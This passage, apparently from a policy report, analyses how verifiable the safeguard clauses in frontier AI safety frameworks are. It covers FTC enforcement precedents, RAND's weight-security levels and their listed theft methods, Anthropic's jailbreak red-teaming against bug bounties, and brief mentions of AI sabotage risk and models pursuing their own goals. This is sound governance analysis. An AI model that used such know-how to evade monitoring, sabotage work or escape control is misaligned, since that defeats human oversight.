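Three years later another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, ruled against the FTC in a case about LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. The FTC had ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. According to WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018), the court objected that the order did not tell LabMD to stop any specific practice and instead held the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The vagueness mattered, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), because a court can enforce such an order only on clear and convincing evidence of a violation, and the judges thought "reasonable" too vague for the FTC ever to produce that evidence.

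The rulings are compatible. The Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, according to Justia's case summary, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). So a general duty can support a complaint about past conduct that fell far below any plausible standard, even though its wording may be too loose to serve as an instruction about what to build next.

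A safeguard clause in a framework is closer to the LabMD order, because it concerns what the developer must put in place in future. Boshell's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* describes the FTC's usual requirements as risk-based, neutral between technologies and reliant on evolving industry standards. Many frameworks could fairly be described the same way. LabMD concerned a government order that a court could punish a company for disobeying, so it doesn't make such clauses void. But if the FTC could not prove a breach of "reasonable" in court, an outsider who has only the published text is unlikely to prove a breach of "appropriate".

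A framework that a company writes for itself also lacks much of what made the general duty workable in Wyndham. As the Third Circuit recounts, Congress chose not to list the forbidden practices and left the FTC to develop the rule. The duty was backed by a statutory test, official guidance, earlier cases, and an agency separate from the companies it judged. A developer that promises "appropriate" security in a voluntary framework usually also decides what is appropriate and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

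The closest parallel to a framework is Wyndham's privacy policy, the subject of a claim that was not before the appeals court. The policy told customers that the company protected their information with "industry standard practices" and "commercially reasonable efforts", and it mentioned encryption and firewalls. The FTC alleged that the policy was deceptive because Wyndham had not used these safeguards as described. Wyndham could hardly complain that it had no notice of promises it wrote itself. The trial court allowed the deception claim to go ahead too, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Third Circuit Affirms FTC's Ability to Bring Cybersecurity Enforcement Actions*.

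The FTC could bring that claim much more easily because Wyndham had named specific measures, and a missing firewall contradicts a statement about firewalls. If Wyndham had mentioned only "industry standard practices", the FTC would first have had to establish what was standard for hotels in 2008.

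## What happens when a framework points to an outside security standard?

"Industry best practice" is a weak requirement partly because it doesn't identify a document. A developer can fix this by naming one, such as a published standard or a research report that ranks levels of protection. This is called incorporation by reference. It can make a short clause far more demanding than it looks, because a phrase like "security level 3" may bring in dozens of controls, depending on which parts of the document the developer adopts.

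### RAND's five security levels

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level has a goal, which specifies the attackers a system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimates are the minimum needed to stop them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
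|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, network encryption, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
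| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies running standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states running their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

To build the lists, RAND interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 methods of stealing model weights, in nine categories. The methods range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribing staff, tapping cables and breaking in with weapons. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for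 the attackers at SL1 to SL3 but feasible for states. The overview tables list more than 160 measures, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

The goals are hedged. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, and an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Neither phrase gives a probability, so the goals alone are about as hard to test as G42's "highly unlikely". The lists of measures give an auditor something more definite to check.

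### What SL3 would require of a developer

SL2 doesn't cover an employee with legitimate access who wants to sell the weights to a criminal group, although RAND calls employees one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers employees and adds about 40 measures to the roughly 65 in the levels below.

At SL3, the employee could use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. The developer would keep the weights in centrally managed storage on dedicated devices and require controls such as approval from several people for sensitive operations. Staff would monitor those operations by hand while automated systems looked for unusual activity. The developer would also set up honeypots, which are decoys that an honest employee has no reason to touch.

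Other controls guard against attacks that bypass the software. Guards or locks protect the data centre at all times, and staff sweep it for intruders and hidden devices. A cap on the number of queries from one account makes it harder to reconstruct the model from its answers. The developer must also secure its supply chain, in which RAND includes air conditioners. An elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code tries to break in, including by simulating an insider attack.

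An auditor could check much of this, such as whether the weights are on dedicated devices and whether one person can approve a sensitive operation alone. But some items in the overview are as loosely worded as the frameworks. For example, honeypots must be "effective", and supply chain security must be "commensurate" with the developer's own. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

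### The top levels may be out of reach

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It saw no way for off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist. SecurityWeek reported at the time that putting the measures in place could take five years.

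The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even if a developer installed every measure on the SL4 list, an expert could therefore still reasonably argue that a state would get in.

### How Google DeepMind pairs capabilities with security levels

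Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* pairs each of its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, with a recommended security level. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, contains five pairings.

| Capability threshold | Security level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps low- to medium-resourced actors cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the actors who gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
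| Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the weights, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models |
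| Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far greater capabilities |

Google DeepMind considers the drawbacks of stricter security as well as the danger of theft. For cyber capabilities, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but recommends a security level that isn't designed to stop them, because it judges that a higher level would hinder innovation too much.

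Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as a higher security bar for misuse risks. It starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, largely the attackers RAND assigns to SL3. The added measures "may include" background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a 24-hour response team. Outsiders can tell that Level 2+ is higher than SL2, but not how far it falls short of SL3.

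Google DeepMind also adopts less of RAND's report than the level numbers might suggest. In a footnote, it says it is adopting RAND's goals and principles, not the lists of measures. Level 3 "may include" steps to prevent one person from gaining access alone, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. If Google DeepMind applied level 3 to a model but let one engineer copy the weights without a second approval, that would work against the goal of stopping insiders, but it wouldn't contradict a list of measures the level "may include". The reference to RAND therefore specifies which attacker to defend against, but not which safeguards must be in place or how to test them.

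Google DeepMind has a fair reason for this choice. RAND described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", meant to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. A company with unusual systems may well be able to stop the same attackers by different means. But Google DeepMind could have adopted the measures as a default and explained any substitutions, which would have given outsiders something to check.

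The recommended level isn't a firm minimum either. Google DeepMind can accept different security for a model if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what competitors apply to models with similar capabilities. In that case, the requirement comes from competitors' practice instead of from RAND.

### Anthropic's "roughly in line with RAND SL4"

Anthropic writes that adequate protection at two of its capability thresholds "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". One threshold covers models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The other covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI.

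Both mentions are in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, beside a column for Anthropic's own plan. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally. For the weapons threshold, it plans to use its existing level of protection more widely. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" security projects to explore how to stop the best-resourced attackers, along with thorough logging of its AI development. If Anthropic reached either threshold with security well below SL4, it would fall short of its advice to the industry without breaking a commitment.

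Anthropic presents this as a response to competition, arguing that one careful company cannot keep the world safe if others take fewer precautions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the February 2026 rewrite turned SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation but did not lower any of Anthropic's existing safeguards.

The recommendation can also become weaker or stronger, because it depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible international safety regime. Members of such a regime would no longer count as threats to one another's weights, so if the leading cyber powers all joined, "roughly in line with SL4" could come to require less security.

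### Standards that an auditor can certify

Amazon's framework describes encrypting model data with AES-256 and protecting the keys with a service certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. AES-256 is a published encryption method with a 256-bit key. FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for the hardware and software that perform encryption and hold keys. Level 3 equipment must resist physical tampering and verify each operator's identity. Accredited laboratories test products against the standard, and the US standards agency, NIST, publishes the certificates.

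An outsider can look up such a certificate without trusting Amazon's description. But the certificate covers only the encryption equipment, which is a small part of what SL3 requires, and doesn't address insiders who are authorised to decrypt the weights. Amazon's clause is easier to verify than Google DeepMind's level 3, but it commits Amazon to much less.

Some well-known security schemes examine a whole organisation but give it more freedom to decide what the auditor will check. Under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a company defines which parts of its business are covered, assesses its risks and chooses controls to match. An accredited body then certifies the management system. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls meet general security criteria. For a "Type II" report, the accountant also tests whether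 the controls worked over a period of months. Either document could be genuine and still leave out the servers that hold the weights, so a framework that cites one should state what that document covers.

A reference to "NIST" alone specifies even less, because the agency publishes many kinds of document. Its Cybersecurity Framework lets each organisation define its own requirements, and RAND warns that organisations can then reach very different ideas of adequate security. NIST SP 800-171 lists specific requirements for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would align with guidance including SOC 2 and another NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, "where appropriate", so the company could decide which parts applied.

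RAND's levels rely on several of these standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent", and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's security requirements for cloud services. A developer that adopted the full SL4 list would take on some requirements that auditors already know how to assess. Google DeepMind adopts only the goals, so it also leaves out these requirements.

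### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference names a particular version of a document, and a moving reference follows whatever version is current. A fixed reference can become outdated. For example, NIST published FIPS 140-3, the successor to FIPS 140-2, in 2019 and scheduled the remaining 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026. A developer that promised only FIPS 140-2 could keep its promise by using equipment certified to the superseded standard.

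A security standard can also become inadequate suddenly. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether or not AES-256 is affected, a framework that names one encryption method won't require a better one until the developer revises it.

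A reference to the latest version of a standard avoids that problem but lets the standards body change what the developer has promised. The second revision of SP 800-171 had 110 requirements, while the third, from May 2024, has 97, partly because NIST merged some of them. If a clause cites "SP 800-171" without a revision number, it is unclear which list applies. The developer could solve this by naming the current revision and promising either to adopt each new one within, say, a year or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

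RAND's goals differ from both kinds of reference because their wording can stay the same while the work needed to meet them grows. As attackers improve, stopping a cybercrime syndicate takes more work than it did in 2024. RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024 and expected to correct its lists later. A developer that follows only the 2024 list may eventually miss the goal. Following the goal alone would leave it without a list to show an auditor.

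Vague wording can also leave it unclear how much of a standard a developer must meet. "Certified to" a standard means that someone else has checked, and "compliant with" it at least means that the developer meets every requirement, but "aligned with" has no settled threshold. The SL1 to SL3 lists together contain more than 100 measures, so a developer that had adopted 90 could plausibly call itself aligned with SL3, even if the missing measures were the ones that stop insiders. RAND points out that heavy investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

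Even a soft reference rules out some conduct. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. SL2 calls for keeping weights only on servers. A developer that left copies on laptops would have trouble calling its security "aligned with" the SL2 measures.

### Turning RAND's levels into something auditable

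Nobody can currently obtain an accredited SL3 certificate. Certification would require a body to maintain the requirements, an agreed test for each one, auditors whose competence someone has checked, and a way to withdraw a certificate when a developer no longer meets the requirements. RAND supplied a useful shared scale and a detailed starting list, but a developer that claims to have reached SL3 is still reporting its own judgement or that of a consultant it has chosen.

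Work on formal requirements has started with SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first revision of a standard for AI data centres and assumes the same attackers as RAND's SL5. Its requirements are meant to suit how AI developers work, limit the loss of productivity and be able to change over time. Starting with SL5 makes some sense, since RAND warned that parts of the work could take years. But Google DeepMind's pairings stop at level 4 and Anthropic's recommendation at roughly SL4, so an auditor could not work out what either company's text requires from a finished SL5 standard alone.

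In July 2026, RAND extended its approach to the techniques and know-how used to build advanced models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposed five levels of protection for them, based on 44 attack routes. These secrets are harder to contain than weights, since a person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. RAND calls the framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". It describes what each level would involve and leaves the choice of level to others.

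### Why deployment safeguards have no equivalent scale

No widely accepted scale ranks classifiers, usage monitoring and user vetting the way RAND ranks the security of model weights. Google DeepMind's framework assigns a numbered security level to each capability threshold, but for deployment safeguards it describes a process of developing protections, testing them and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company says deployment safeguards need more repeated adjustment than security measures and depend more on the capability in question.

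Developers securing model weights could draw on decades of experience in other industries. Many of the ways to steal a model are also used to steal other files, and RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 routes it listed in the real world. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons have a much shorter track record. Even within weight security, RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain about attacks and defences specific to AI.

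The harm is also harder to define in a way that suits every developer. Taking a complete copy of the weights is theft at any company, but whether an answer gives dangerous help depends on the user's skill, the rest of the conversation and what other sources already provide. Google DeepMind considers whether a competitor's public model has the same capability with weaker safeguards, so whether a given classifier is adequate might change from month to month.

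Jailbreak resistance is also harder to test than tamper resistance. A laboratory can publish its method for testing a tamper-resistant device, because a device that passes does resist that kind of tampering. If the laboratory published a fixed set of jailbreaks, developers could train classifiers that block those jailbreaks but not new ones. Keeping the set secret would make the test harder to game, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever ran it.

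Developers therefore tend to compare deployment safeguards with their own benchmarks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company reached its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It compared an automated system with bounties run from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers. The result is concrete, but another developer's bounty might attract better attackers or pay them more, so meeting the same goal elsewhere could mean something quite different.

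A framework could rank the attackers that deployment safeguards face, from a novice with a free account to a state-backed team, but there is no agreed list of controls that reliably stop each group.

### The standards body proposed in September 2026

A standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

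*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary by 李 of The Information's report, says the body would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit independent auditors and spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. The last of these tasks bears directly on vague safeguard clauses. If the body published an agreed list of measures for SL3 and accredited auditors to check them, Google DeepMind could cite that list instead of describing measures a level "may include".

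The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel its members. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, Stan writes, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration. They went ahead without that oversight, and reports of the plan did not describe any enforcement powers. Companies that write the standard for their own safeguards also have an interest in one they can already meet.

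Membership was also unsettled. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of openly published models in the first round of assessments, according to 李. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

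Auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. Hashim and colleagues reported that in December the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by then could check an encryption certificate against a published standard, but would have to agree with the developer on what "security level 3" requires before checking a claim to meet it.

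## What happens when the safeguard level is the developer's own and not yet written?

RAND published all five of its security levels at once. A developer can instead create its own scale and promise to define the highest levels as its models approach them. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and has since rewritten the policy that contains them eight times.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

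In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the leading models of the day. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that had low-level autonomous abilities. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist, the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built, and Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it".

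Anthropic therefore made what it called iterative commitments. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on.

The scope of that promise was unclear. In its introduction, Anthropic discussed future levels "and their safety measures", which suggests that it would define the safeguards too. But in its list of commitments, it promised only to define ASL-4 evaluations, the tests for detecting a model at that level, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Under this wording, Anthropic could have kept its promise by publishing tests without any safeguards.

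Anthropic's 2023 policy did not define what ASL-4 would require, but another clause made up for much of this gap. If tests suggested that a model was close to the next level and that level was still undefined, Anthropic promised not to resume training until it had defined the level, updated the policy and put the containment measures (mainly security) in place.

ASL-3 itself was fairly detailed. It required that world-class experts spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each dangerous topic and fail to extract seriously useful help. Anthropic would keep logs of requests and answers for at least 30 days, which an auditor could check. It would also fix a new jailbreak promptly, for example in half the time someone would realistically need to cause a catastrophe with it. That deadline depends on an estimate of how long an attacker would need. If Anthropic estimated eight weeks, it would have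 four to fix the jailbreak, but a critic who estimated two weeks would expect a fix within one.

### ASL-3 became less detailed and ASL-4 stayed blank

Anthropic said that Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". According to the summary in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), deployment safeguards had to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and security measures had to keep a model "highly protected" against non-state attackers trying to steal its weights.

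On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published many details of its planned ASL-3 safeguards on its policy updates page, outside the policy itself. The deployment plan had four layers: access controls, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that can use a more capable model, and detection and quick repair of successful jailbreaks. The security plan had seventeen headings and included decoy files that look like model weights. Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding", so it could drop any item that the policy didn't also require.

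ASL-4 remained undefined. In version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. That was about two months before it first activated ASL-3, by which time it should have kept the 2023 promise. Version 2.2 contained two capability thresholds that called for ASL-4 safeguards:

- For models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 security and deployment safeguards. It planned to explain what those involved "in a future update".
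- For models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, it required ASL-4 security "at minimum". Its only description of that standard was that it would protect against theft of the weights by state-level attackers.

Version 2.2 did commit Anthropic to describing the safeguards required for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. This deadline is a reasonable way to defer a specification, because outsiders who cannot yet judge the content can still check whether the description came before the model.

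The future update never came. The next version was 3.0, in which Anthropic stopped using ASLs for future safeguards.

### A "strong argument" instead of ASL-4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite, and the company made four smaller revisions by July. Appendix B of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that Anthropic still uses ASLs to refer to its current protections. For future models, the company found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should make about risk and which attackers that argument should cover. Anthropic also says it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed, but it hopes to become more specific over time.

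Anthropic had already tried something similar. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, along with an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and version 3.0 took effect two weeks later.

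A "strong argument" is an outcome target that puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic sometimes describes the attackers in detail. For models that could automate research, it recommends that a developer show that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It is much less specific about what evidence a developer needs. One developer might cite two weeks of failed attempts by hired attackers, another might cite its model's poor results on laboratory tasks, and both could call their arguments strong.

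Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate, but until those third parties exist, the developer judges its own argument.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the basic design principle of the policy's new version and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The promise to describe ASL-4 before training or deploying a model that needed it is a good example, since it would have given outsiders something to hold Anthropic to.

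### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's table in version 3.4 has one column for the company's own plan and another for industry-wide recommendations, which it won't commit to following alone. For most thresholds, Anthropic does say how far it expects to meet those recommendations.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends any frontier developer argue | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
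|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed for new kinds of these weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on specific threats | The same for well-resourced groups | It doesn't say |
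| Has enough access and ability for sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe | Describe the models, monitoring and level of risk in its Risk Reports | AI systems won't carry out such sabotage | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, a stronger red team and externally reviewed reports | No user, thief or insider will get significant help, and the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves | It broadly expects to "lead the industry" in reducing risk, without a guarantee |

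In the company's column, Anthropic promises to describe its safeguards against sabotage but does not specify any. It could meet that part of its plan by reporting that its monitoring was poor.

According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no separate plans, though much of it is worded as things "we will" do. Much of the list for automated research comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document of goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments. Readers have to trace each item to its source to find out how binding it is.

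Anthropic has changed its commitment even for ASL-3, the level it has written and built. In 2025, it required the safeguards to be robust to persistent misuse. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but only hopes and expects that they will remain robust, because attackers adapt. The new commitment is more honest about what a developer can control, but a successful attack would no longer be enough to show that Anthropic had broken it.

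The industry column can become binding on Anthropic in one situation. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations and delay development if necessary. To tell whether this applied, an outsider would need to know both Anthropic's actual lead and the lead it believed it had.

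Readers now know more than they did in 2025 about what Anthropic thinks highly capable models need. Version 2.2 described ASL-4 security in a single phrase, while version 3.4 lists likely measures and refers to RAND's SL4. But version 2.2 required protection against state-level theft, and version 3.4 only recommends it.

### Public goals that Anthropic grades itself

The Roadmap contains Anthropic's most specific plans for future safeguards. Anthropic describes its contents as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". The policy requires Anthropic to maintain a Roadmap, report whether it has met its goals and set new ones when it has. Anthropic could miss every goal and still comply with the policy, as long as it reported the misses.

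Anthropic hopes that publishing goals will force its departments to work together on safety projects that compete with commercial priorities. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because the company cannot reach it. The old versions are public, so readers can compare them to see how well Anthropic has kept to this.

One goal was to explore what Anthropic's main systems would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so it could spend the resources on more immediate security improvements. In October it marked the goal as completed and said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had built working prototypes, which went beyond the inventory and cost analysis the first phase required, but had not focused on physical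 security. Readers can debate whether that counts as completion only because Anthropic published both the goal and the result.

Another goal, due on 1 October, involved systematically checking whether Anthropic's Claude models and their training data followed the company's published principles for them. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It had carried out many of the checks, but had tested its arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because this had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. Anthropic is now reconsidering which alignment goals to set, and the Roadmap has none with a deadline. Alignment assessments are still in the policy's plan for automated research.

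### The red-teaming goal

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that was much easier to check. For its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, it aimed to match the combined abilities of its hundreds of bug bounty participants by 1 January 2027. It would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of old Roadmap goals, gives 6 October as the completion date. Anthropic had taken eight questions from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers and tested its automated system on them against three generations of those classifiers, 24 combinations in all. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

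Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 results aren't independent, since each question appears three times, but the system came out ahead on all eight questions. If it had been no better than the best human, and each question had been a coin toss, the chance of it coming out ahead on all eight would have been 1 in 256.

Anthropic's goal of "World-class internal red-teaming" could be checked because Anthropic named a group to compare itself with, a subject and a date, and published the counts. The title alone would have been too vague to check. An outside tester with access to the bounty submissions and the old classifiers could repeat the comparison.

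The result doesn't confirm the whole goal. It concerns biological weapons classifiers, while the goal also covered chemical weapons. Anthropic compared its system with the best human submission for each question, which isn't quite the same as the participants' collective ability. If forty people found forty different ways past a classifier and the system found one better way, the system would score higher but might miss weaknesses the group had found. Anthropic doesn't explain in the update how it scored the submissions, or how it would have weighed one excellent jailbreak against many mediocre ones.

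The goal also measures how good Anthropic is at finding weaknesses, so reaching it doesn't show that the classifiers are strong. To show that, Anthropic would need to use the system to improve the classifiers, then report how often the improved versions fail.

Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and decided that the system had passed. It names no outside checker in the update, though it plans to publish a more detailed account. GovAI makes the broader criticism that the Roadmap and Risk Reports still depend largely on self-reporting. Anthropic plans to have a third party review its compliance about once a year, but only to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published a grade for the red-teaming goal without considering whether Anthropic deserved it.

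### The unwritten top levels at OpenAI and G42

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also defines its top capability level, Critical, but doesn't specify which safeguards and security controls would be sufficient for it. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified them.

This is close to Anthropic's 2023 rule and stronger than a promise to provide details in a future update. OpenAI would clearly break its commitment if it announced that a model had reached Critical and kept training it without a standard. The halt also gives OpenAI a reason to write the standard early. However, it gives OpenAI a strong reason not to declare a model Critical, so outsiders have more reason to worry about borderline cases. A short, weak standard would also end the halt as quickly as a demanding one. OpenAI is now rewriting this framework, so the rule may change.

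G42 specifies a result for its fourth security level but has put off listing the measures. That result is nearly identical to the third level's, so a reader cannot tell from it what G42 would have to add when a model moved up to the fourth. G42 does identify the attacker, a group backed by a state programme, which Anthropic's version 2.2 does not do for its ASL-4 deployment safeguards.

### What readers learned when a threshold arrived

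For example, before Anthropic's threshold for automated research was reached, anyone could read which abilities would trigger the plan, which attackers a strong argument should address, and which Roadmap goals were due. In a part of the Roadmap dating from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models might fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expected to have achieved most of its Roadmap goals by then.

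On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had already met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the announcement in an amended securities filing and no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company based its judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the Roadmap's estimate. Even so, the Roadmap goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development, and using AI to search them for threats, wasn't due for another seven weeks. Anthropic had not broken a commitment, because the policy sets no deadline for these measures. Version 2.2 at least required the company to describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached a threshold.

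It is unclear which duties began that day. Under version 3.4, a heavily redacted Risk Report must go through full external review if it covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold. But according to Zinner, Anthropic had published an assessment the day before the filing that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. A company can therefore meet the threshold on the basis of expected progress before any particular model crosses it, while the review rule depends on a model crossing it. Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

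The date when the threshold was crossed is also uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by 15 July. If so, a reader waiting for an announcement would have learned about it almost four months late.

Some of the relevant information may never be public. Anthropic shares the full Roadmap with its full-time employees but redacts the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. Zinner reports that the forecasts behind the November decision aren't fully public either, and that the filing doesn't identify which future models Anthropic has in mind. Version 2.2 settled only one point about ASL-4, that its security would have to stop a state from stealing the weights, so no one can check whether Anthropic's eventual protections are weaker than ASL-4 would have been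 in other respects.

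## Who decides that safeguards are sufficient, and by what test?

A developer that hasn't written down a safeguard level can still promise not to release a dangerous model until it has judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's framework takes this approach to misuse, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI doesn't specify how unlikely it has to make such harm, so how strict the promise is depends on who makes the decision and what test they apply.

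### How OpenAI decides

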